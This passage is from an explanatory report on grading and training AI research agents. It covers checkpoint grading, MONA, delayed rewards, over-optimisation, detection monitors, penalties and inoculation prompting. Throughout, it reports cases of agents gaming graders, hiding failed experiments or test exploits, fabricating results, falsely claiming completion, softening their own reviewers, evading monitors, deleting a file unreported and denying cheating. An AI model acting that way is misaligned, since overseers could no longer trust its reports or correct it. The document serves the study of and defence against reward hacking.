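The training loop gets slower and more expensive as projects get longer. The laboratory's agents spend 2,000 working days a week on 1,000 two-day reports. If each project took ten days, they would finish 200 a week. Each training step uses 128 attempts, so that is enough for one or two steps a week instead of eight. People are giving agents longer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who had asked it for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold after the start of 2026.

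### One score for two days of work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model use to write one machine-learning paper. With that budget, four attempts at one project could cost $12,000, and a training step of 128 attempts could cost $384,000, not including the cost of the experiments. A laboratory might save money by comparing attempts at different projects, but then an attempt could beat the average just because its project was easy.

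In a long project, a mistake in the first few hours can spoil days of competent work. Both agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main runs gave up their most ambitious research targets within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Some mistakes surface only after the work is finished. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results in October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

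A single final score is also the only feedback the agent gets on all the decisions it made. If a report scores badly because of a choice in the first hour, training also makes the careful analysis in the last hour less likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The errors cancel out over many attempts, because careful analysis appears more often in good reports than in bad ones, but long projects allow few attempts.

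Suppose a project has n stages that contribute equally and independently to the variation in final scores. Each stage accounts for 1/n of the variance, and the rest is noise to an agent learning about that stage. Learning from the final score (an outcome-based reward) therefore takes about n times as many attempts as learning from an equally accurate score for each stage (a step-based reward). With four stages, an agent learns about as much from 1,000 attempts with only a final score as from 250 attempts with every stage scored.

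### Grading at checkpoints

The laboratory can grade the agent's plan, data, results and report separately, with a checkpoint as each is handed in. But when four copies of the agent attempt the same project, they are following different plans by the second checkpoint, so their scores are no longer comparable. One solution is to save the project at each checkpoint and have all four copies continue from the same saved version. This takes no more agent time than four separate attempts, but the grader has to score 16 pieces of work instead of four, and the laboratory gets four reports on one experiment instead of four experiments.

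A grader that rewards progress at each checkpoint may discourage the agent from abandoning a bad plan. Kirgis and colleagues' agents already had this problem, making small corrections but never restarting, even though their own reviews were repeatedly negative. The grader should therefore give a well-argued decision to start again as much credit as progress on a sound plan.

A checkpoint also needs a strict grader. The agents weren't allowed to start writing their papers in the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a second AI agent working for the main one, rated the exploration sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

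### Summaries, spot checks and repeated steps

A two-day project might leave a record of 5 million tokens, too long for the grader to read closely. Another model can summarise the record one 10,000-token section at a time, and the grader can read the 500 summaries. But summaries can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five because it had instructions to double-check their work.

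The grader can check the summaries by reading some of the raw sections. If it reads 50 at random, a tenth of the record, it has a 10% chance of finding a problem that appears in one section and about a 65% chance of finding one that appears in ten. Random reading is a poor way to find a single concealed step. For some problems, a script can search the whole record with little compute, for example by counting the experiments the agent started and comparing the total with the number in the report.

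Neither method establishes that the agent ran an experiment correctly. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. To check, the grader can repeat the steps that the conclusion depends on most. If the flattery project trained 12 models for two hours each, repeating one training run would add two hours to a 48-hour project. If three of the 12 results were fabricated, repeating one run chosen at random would have a 25% chance of exposing a fabrication.

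Rerunning an experiment can't show whether it was worth running. The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied code to reproduce every result in the two papers they wrote, but the experts rejected both papers for poorly chosen data and unsupported conclusions.

### Scoring what a step should achieve

Checkpoint scores help with credit assignment, but the agent may still learn to do one stage in a way that raises its score at a later one. For example, it could build a flattery test that also counts a warm tone as flattery, so that its results look more impressive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that removes this incentive.

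Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent's action at step i on the sum of the rewards from then on (leaving out any discount for later ones):

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where T is the last step. MONA trains it on

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help the rest of the project. The training is short-sighted, but the approval isn't, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead in ways that the overseer understands.

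Suppose the grader gives 60 to both a careful flattery test and one that wrongly counts tone. The careful test leads to modest results that score 50, and the faulty one to striking results that score 90. Ordinary training adds these scores, so it favours the faulty test by 150 to 110. MONA instead adds the grader's score for each test's expected usefulness. If the grader misses the fault and gives each test 20 for this, both total 80 and training favours neither. If the grader even slightly doubts the faulty test, training favours the careful one.

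Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

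In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the decisions, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalised this. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality.

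The third experiment used a simple grid, where an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first block. When training took enough future steps into account, the agent learned to obstruct the camera and push in a second block for another reward, but it didn't learn to do this with MONA. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed to learn from more future steps to do the task well, though some settings still gave good performance without tampering.

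The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from each rewritten application. The agent then learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through tone. They warn that a powerful predictor can cause the same problem, because it may approve a trick that it predicts will earn a high reward. The laboratory should therefore ask its grader whether a step is good research, not what score the project will get.

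MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that returned the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as a single step is too small to do unacceptable harm.

The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that top players at first took for a blunder, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. A research agent could likewise lose unusual but productive ideas. Graders may be getting better at judging steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions. In that test, Claude matched the human researcher's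 judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A laboratory would still need to check such a grader's step scores against specialists'.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct it. Newer agents attempt tricks that take several steps. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

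### Waiting for the result

Some work that is hard to judge today will be easier to judge later, once graders can see whether a forecast was right, code worked in production, or the predictions in a strategy memo came true. Forecasts are the easiest to turn into a reward. If the agent gives an event probability p, the reward can be 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. On average, the agent earns most by giving the probability it believes.

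Memos are harder to grade by their results. If people act on a memo's warning, they may prevent the failure it predicted, and the memo will look wrong. A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the memo's argument.

Waiting for results also slows learning. The regret bound guarantees nothing until the number of training rounds exceeds the square of the delay. The table applies this condition to weekly training, using illustrative delays.

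| Late result | Wait | Weekly rounds before the bound can guarantee anything |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of next week's experiment | 1 week | More than 1 |
| Code in production | 6 weeks | More than 36 |
| Predictions in a strategy memo | 26 weeks | More than 676, or 13 years |

By the time the memo's predictions resolve, the laboratory has updated the agent 26 times, so the result evaluates a version that nobody uses any more. A late result is usually more useful for checking the grader than for training the agent. If the grader gave high scores to memos whose predictions failed, the laboratory can find out why and correct the grader before it grades the next batch.

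The results of other work never become clear soon enough to use in grading. Even after two years, experts may still disagree about whether an alignment research agenda was sound. Redwood Research places some of the most important work in this group, including work to make it safer to hand decisions over to later AI systems. For such work, the laboratory has to rely on judgements of the reasoning.

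Rewarding distant outcomes also gives the agent more opportunities to tamper with them. Suppose the laboratory rewards a report if a second team reproduces its result two months later. The agent could earn the reward by doing good research, but it could also give the second team data with the same fault as its own, or offer to write their analysis code. Ordinary training reinforces whichever actions come before the reward, including any that nobody noticed. People should measure late results with data and tests that the agent can't change, and even then it is safer not to use the results as a direct reward.

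### Who judged long research tasks in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Such a change wouldn't matter in training, which compares attempts at the same task.

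Before OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, its estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The classifier's verdicts could serve as rewards for tasks with a clear result, since they are automatic and cover real work. But if training also left out uncertain outcomes, it would repeat Cursor's mistake with invalid tool calls, because the agent could avoid a low score by making its failures hard to identify. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention, so some of the credit would belong to people, but rewarding only unaided success would teach the agent not to ask for help.

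Anthropic measured the share of its research and development work that Claude led, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time and relied partly on ratings by Claude. The share would be a bad reward because it measures who did the work rather than how well it was done. An agent could raise its score by taking over tasks it does badly. Ratings by a related model might also miss the same faults the agent misses.

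Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, used a measured result instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so a grader that read only the write-ups would have rewarded the overstatement. The measured gain could serve as a reward, but the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test also stops measuring invention once the human method appears in a model's training data.

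Kirgis and colleagues had the best-informed judges. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked people who had written the original papers to review the agents' papers as conference submissions. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, but the reviewers found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new paper had most of the same problems.

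These expert reviews are better suited to testing a grader than to training an agent. Each took days, and the reviewers already had their own answer to the question, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Two low scores on different projects also provide no comparison between better and worse work for an agent to learn from.

The agents' own AI reviewers were fast enough to supply rewards, and they found many of the same faults as the experts. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show they were accurate, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. The AI reviewers were milder than the experts, mostly giving "weak reject", and listed serious faults alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead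 of fixing the research. Training on these reviews could reinforce this unless the grader gave much more weight to the serious faults.

### One project with four checkpoints

Suppose the laboratory grades the flattery project at four checkpoints, and all four copies of the agent start each stage from the same saved work. After each checkpoint, the laboratory picks one copy's work at random as the starting point for the next stage, so that the agent also practises improving mediocre work.

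| Checkpoint | Hour | What the grader does | Scores of the four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 | Judges whether the experiment could answer the question | 50, 60, 60, 70 |
| Data and flattery test | 14 | Examines the data and tries the test on sample replies | 50, 50, 60, 80 |
| Results | 38 | Counts the experiments in the record and repeats one training run | 25, 70, 70, 75 |
| Report | 48 | Compares the conclusion with the results | 60, 70, 70, 80 |

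The best plan controls for document length, but the laboratory happens to pick one of the plans that scored 60, which doesn't control for length. In the next stage, three of the four copies carry out that plan. The fourth measures the documents, finds that those it is about to remove are three times as long as the rest, and changes the plan. A grader that rewarded only progress would have marked the fourth copy down for having less data ready than the others, but this copy scores 80, 20 above the average.

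The laboratory picks the corrected version for the third stage. One copy runs nine versions of the experiment and reports only the one with the largest effect. The grader finds the other eight in the record and gives the copy a score of 25, which is 35 below the average. Training therefore discourages the omission without discouraging the good decision about document length in the previous stage. A grader that saw only the final report might have rewarded this copy for its striking result.

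The grader scores 16 pieces of work on this project. At Sauron's price of about $3 each, that costs $48, compared with $12 for grading four finished reports. For 250 projects a week, grading costs $12,000 instead of $3,000, plus the cost of the repeated training runs.

The best report gives a 70% probability that the effect will also appear in a larger model, and the grader accepts this as reasonable. Eight weeks later, a second team trains a larger model without the documents, measures flattery with a test the agent has never seen, and doesn't find the effect.

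The laboratory adds this result to a list of late results rather than using it to update the agent's weights, because forecasts of 70% should be wrong 30% of the time and one failure can't show which stage, if any, was at fault. Suppose the grader has accepted a forecast of 70% on each of 40 projects, and the effect has appeared in the larger model in only 20 of them. Accurate forecasts would have led to about 28, and chance would rarely account for a difference of more than six. Specialists then read the 20 failed projects and find that the grader gives too much weight to experiments on a single small model. The laboratory updates the grader with their assessments, and the agent's next plans get lower scores if they rely too heavily on such experiments.

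## When the model learns to please the grader

The grader in the running example passes 90% of good reports and 10% of bad ones. The laboratory measured those rates on reports the agent wrote before it trained on the grader's scores, and training changes the rates.

### Errors gather where the grader misses them

At first, the grader catches faults in nine out of ten bad reports and misses every fault in the tenth. Each weight update makes high-scoring text more probable, so the bad reports that it catches become rarer and the ones that it misses become more common. The odds that a bad report passes start at 1 to 9. If training doubles them every month, they reach 16 to 9 after four months, which is a pass rate of 64%. This happens without any change to the grader, and the agent doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone.

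Suppose the laboratory looks a little earlier, when 60% of bad reports pass.

| Of 1,000 reports | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 200 | 200 |
| Good reports that pass | 180 | 180 |
| Bad reports that pass | 80 | 480 |
| Share of passed reports that are good | 69% | 27% |

The agent writes exactly as many good reports as before, even though its pass rate has risen from 26% to 66%. Real training would probably improve some reports too. But even if the number of good reports doubled to 400, 360 good and 360 bad ones would pass, so a pass would still be weaker evidence that a report is good than it was before training.

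### Why the two scores part

The earlier formula for a small training step explains why the reference score often rises at first and then falls. Let the grader's score for an attempt be Q + U, where Q is its quality, as specialists would score it, and U is credit it didn't earn. One step changes the average quality roughly in proportion to

Var(Q) + Cov(Q, U),

where Var is the variance among attempts at the same task and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if the attempts with more unearned credit tend to be worse. The same step changes the grader's average score in proportion to Var(Q + U), which can't be negative. The grader's score therefore tends to keep rising for as long as it gives different attempts different scores.

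Suppose that early in training, quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and is uncorrelated with unearned credit. The first expression is then 100, and quality improves. Later, the attempts are more alike in quality, with a standard deviation of 4, and differ more in unearned credit, with a standard deviation of 10. If work spent on making a report look good takes effort away from the research, the correlation between quality and unearned credit might be −0.5. The first expression is then 16 − 20 = −4, so quality falls. The grader's score still rises, because Var(Q + U) is 76.

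Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in 2022, using one learned reward model as the grader and a "gold" reward model as the reference. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that optimising against the grader beyond a certain point lowered the score from the gold model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the pattern by giving an AI judge a known bias. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an output had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, and the two scores diverged in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without any added bias scored 47.4, and the model that learned to praise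 itself scored 36.1.

The model tended to exploit a bias sooner if the feature the grader favoured was often present in good work, probably because training reinforced the two together. A research agent might therefore quickly learn to add long lists of caveats, since careful reports also have them.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges with only their natural flaws. Every 25 training steps, they took the requirements that the training judge had newly begun to credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. On medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the weaker judge's new credit at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

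### Which weakness a model exploits first

A grader may have many weaknesses, but a model can learn to exploit only those that its attempts happen to hit during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested whether they could predict which one a model would exploit first. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones, but sometimes accepted a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers defined each trick's exposure as how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

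Training led to exploitation in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the tricks by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in six runs, and ranking them by the model's habits alone would have done so in two. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a standard test and a related judge 93.3%, yet models exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one.

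A laboratory could do the same calculation for its research agent. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 reports a week and leaves out failed experiments in 5% of them, and the grader misses this 40% of the time. About 20 reports a week then earn credit for the omission. In only 0.5% of reports, the agent builds a test that can't fail, but the grader always misses it, so five a week earn credit. Training will probably reinforce the omission first, even though the grader is better at catching it. The useless test could still replace it later. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one.

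Models exploited the judge only on hard problems. Many training programs divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. In a group of eight where a share q of attempts pass, a pass then has an advantage of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)].

If a trick produces the only pass among the eight attempts, its advantage is 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six of them pass. So a successful trick influences training most on tasks the agent can rarely do honestly, and research projects include many of these.

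Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on examples of the tricks because it almost never produced them naturally. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. That is reassuring about stray brackets, but less so about overstated conclusions, which agents already produce without such fine-tuning.

### What users and testers have seen

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 Redwood Research post about overselling and unfinished work also describes how agents got past checks. When a reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, an agent would often call that part future work or blame a time limit that didn't exist. Greenblatt then made agents print, before they could stop, a statement that they had completed a final checklist, but sometimes they printed it without completing the checklist. On some hard tasks with no clean automatic score, Opus 4.6 cheated well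 over half the time.

Greenblatt used separate AI reviewers, which helped, but found four weaknesses:

- An agent that starts its own reviewers sometimes gives them instructions that lead to milder reviews.
- A misleading write-up can convince a reviewer that the work succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer is looking for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings can have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheat accomplish less but look better.
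- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them to look for it and what kind to expect.

The weak link between ratings and progress is the most serious of these problems for training. If the attempts that accomplish least get the highest ratings, the advantage correlation is negative, and training on the ratings makes the agent worse.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone by then. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

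This is one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but other users describe similar problems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that behave well.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in controlled tests. Each model attempts 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The table combines Gray Swan's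 published rates with others from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
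| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best models show that frequent cheating on such tasks isn't inevitable, but a low rate in a test may not carry over to real work if the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and it took one in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a sentence in the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work and are tentative.

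Rates also depend on whether the task is possible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A research agent will sometimes get a question that its data can't answer, so the laboratory should include such questions in its tests.

### From one kind of cheating to others

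An agent that learns to hide failed experiments may also start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that learning to exploit training tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing cheating can bring out the other conduct too. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study in August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

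A model may also learn to pursue a high score in general. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, and reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, producing models that may go against their developers' intentions when they expect a higher reward for it. Such a model can look for a new trick whenever the grader changes, even one it never practised.

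Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The effect carried over to new problems where no teammates' work was visible. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. If the laboratory's agents can read each other's reports, the laboratory should therefore remove any report that involved cheating from their shared files instead of only marking it as rejected.

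### Are these errors harder to spot than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and human researchers are under less of this pressure. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is for. They produce so much research that reviewers may rush, and some of their arguments may eventually be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Finally, agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

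Several things count against this. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch, and that in most fields later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. They think alignment research can't rely on this, because people might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is strong for the final decision to deploy a model but weaker for the flattery report, since the laboratory can repeat the experiment next month at little risk. An agent also leaves a complete record of its work, which human researchers rarely do.

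Some evidence suggests that training does not make errors subtler. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had given undeserved credit and found that the mix of causes hardly changed during training. The model made more errors of the same kinds, so a laboratory might find them by looking for the kinds it already knows. But the models were small, and the three judges that identified the cases would have missed any error that fooled them too.

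### Keeping a second grader out of training

The most direct sign of over-optimisation is a growing gap between the training grader's scores and those of a second grader not used in training. If the first grader's average rises by ten points over a month and the second's by one, most of the apparent gain probably doesn't reflect better work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge in this way and found that a model was learning to satisfy its training judge without writing better answers.

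The second grader should differ from the first in more than its model. If both use the same rubric, both will miss what it leaves out, just as OpenAI's user trial missed the sycophancy. The second grader could instead compare whole reports without a rubric. It also needs to be competent, since a poor grader could miss the same faults.

A second grader becomes less independent whenever the laboratory uses it to make choices. Suppose the laboratory saves 20 versions of the agent and keeps the one that the second grader scores highest. If all 20 are equally good and their average scores have a random error of 2 points, the winner will score, on average, about 3.7 points above their true level. If the second grader favours long reports, the laboratory will also tend to keep versions that write them. Greenblatt noticed a similar effect when a system of agents used regular reviews to decide what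 to work on. Other reviewers then seemed to judge its projects less well. The laboratory therefore still needs the specialists' random audit.

Two other signs don't require a second grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converged as the model learned the rubric's criteria. With the weaker judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the outside panel's scores peaked, although the training judge's scores kept rising. This measure can help show when to stop training, but it doesn't identify what has gone wrong.

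An agent that reads the training records can sometimes identify the fault too. Wang and colleagues built one that compares early outputs with late ones, looks for a habit that is becoming more common among high-scoring outputs, and estimates when it began. It detected the exploitation in all six of their affected runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. A steady rise in self-congratulating answers looks suspicious even if any single one may seem harmless. Each run had only one planted fault, so real training records would be harder to interpret.

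The laboratory can also make the training grader harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the rubric's requirements at each training step, using the same subset for every attempt at a task so that the scores remain comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the requirements worked best. With this method, a model gains less from specialising in a few requirements that the judge credits too easily, but faults that no requirement covers still go unpenalised.

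### Checking the work without the write-up

A persuasive write-up can mislead a reviewer, so the laboratory can withhold it at first. The reviewer sees the instructions, code, data and results, writes its own conclusion, and only then compares it with the agent's. Greenblatt told reviewers not to trust existing descriptions and got a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases. This may not be enough in harder cases, because the code and notes can contain misleading explanations too.

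peralice's test of Fable 5.2 shows how convincing an agent's account can be. An automated grader had marked some of its runs as cheating, and after reading what the model said about them, peralice first suspected that the grader had a bug. A closer look revealed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. Comparing the description with the code exposed the cheating.

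Instructions to the reviewer should also name the kinds of cheating to look for. For the flattery project, these might include unreported experiments, test conversations that also appear in the training data, and changes to the measure of flattery after the results came in. Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several solutions to a task, and it didn't clearly flag that one of them was cheating. When asked directly about cheating, it immediately said so.

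Searching for a specific, defined behavior can work at scale. UK AISI defined cheating on its cybersecurity tests as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule, then had an AI monitor search the full record of each attempt. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found. Because the monitor could still miss some cheating, UK AISI treats the results as minimum estimates.

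Asking the agent whether it cheated is easier but less reliable. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted to unfinished work when asked. But Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the UK tests cheated and that most would not admit it. An admission is therefore worth acting on, but a denial is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. If the laboratory lowers the scores of agents that admit to cheating, it will train them to deny it.

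### Heavy penalties for rare catches

If close inspection catches only a few cheats, the laboratory might try to compensate with a large penalty. Suppose hiding failed experiments raises a report's reward by 0.2. If inspection catches a share q of the reports that do this and wrongly accuses a share φ of honest ones, a penalty P makes hiding them unprofitable on average only if

P(q − φ) > 0.2.

With q = 5% and no false accusations, the penalty P has to be more than 4. If 3% of honest reports are falsely accused, P has to be more than 10, and if 5% are, no penalty is large enough.

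The training method may also limit a penalty's effect. If the program divides by the standard deviation and eight attempts would otherwise score the same, one caught attempt gets an advantage of about −2.5, whether the penalty is 4 or 400. The other seven get about +0.35 each, including any that cheated undetected. The agent may then learn to cheat in ways that inspection misses. A laboratory that relies on penalties should therefore keep at least one detection method out of training, to tell whether cheating has stopped or only become harder to find.

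Prompting can produce a similar shift without any training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. A prompt that listed forbidden shortcuts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, four cheated more than before, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. Threats may work differently when the penalty is applied in training.

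Removing an incentive to misbehave is usually better than punishing the misbehaviour. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. But it also said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Giving permission to seek the score

If some cheating will earn rewards anyway, the developer can try to control what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the developer uses the training instructions to request or permit the bad behaviour. A model that cheats on tests after being told to pass them by any means is following instructions, so training is less likely to make it cheat in general. The developer leaves these instructions out when people use the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that was trained on examples of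 cheating on tests, was instructed to cheat in the prompts, and did not learn to cheat.

Inoculation prompts protect only partly. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's 2025 work found that models trained with them still became somewhat misaligned more broadly and still cheated in use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide such misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A laboratory would therefore have to test an inoculated agent in a wide range of situations, including some that resemble its training.

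Inoculation is harder to use in online training than on practice tasks, because people also use the reports that train the agent, and permission to cheat would defeat the purpose of the work. The laboratory could add the permission to the record after the report is written and train on it as if the permission had been there all along, but Redwood Research expects this to work less well because the agent didn't write the report under those instructions. Repeating the project with the permission in place would avoid the mismatch, but it would mean doing the project twice, and it isn't possible for work with irreversible effects.

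Redwood Research also proposes giving the model a harmless motive for cheating before reinforcement learning begins. It calls this a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries excess water past a dam. This motive would be only to score well on the current task. If the grader then rewarded cheating, training would strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. Once the model is in use, the developer would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so that it has no reason to cheat and its other motives can guide its work.

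Those other motives have to survive training, which Redwood Research considers a major uncertainty. The wish for a high score might displace them, or the model might work less hard once it is promised one. The promise also wouldn't stop cheating that had become a reflex. Redwood Research was still running experiments to test the idea when it presented it, and gave no results.

The promise of a maximum score is hard to combine with online training. An agent whose weekly reports determine its next weight update isn't guaranteed the maximum score, and the method depends on the agent believing what its developer says about scores. The developer could make the promise truthfully only for reports it had decided in advance not to grade. It would have to keep those reports out of training, even if they were the ones most like the hardest work.

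## Using each generation of models to grade the next

Eventually the laboratory will train an agent that does better research than the models inside its grader. The laboratory could then build a new grader from that agent, use the new grader to train an even better agent, and repeat. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification both rely on this idea, as does much of the hope that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

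### A chain of graders

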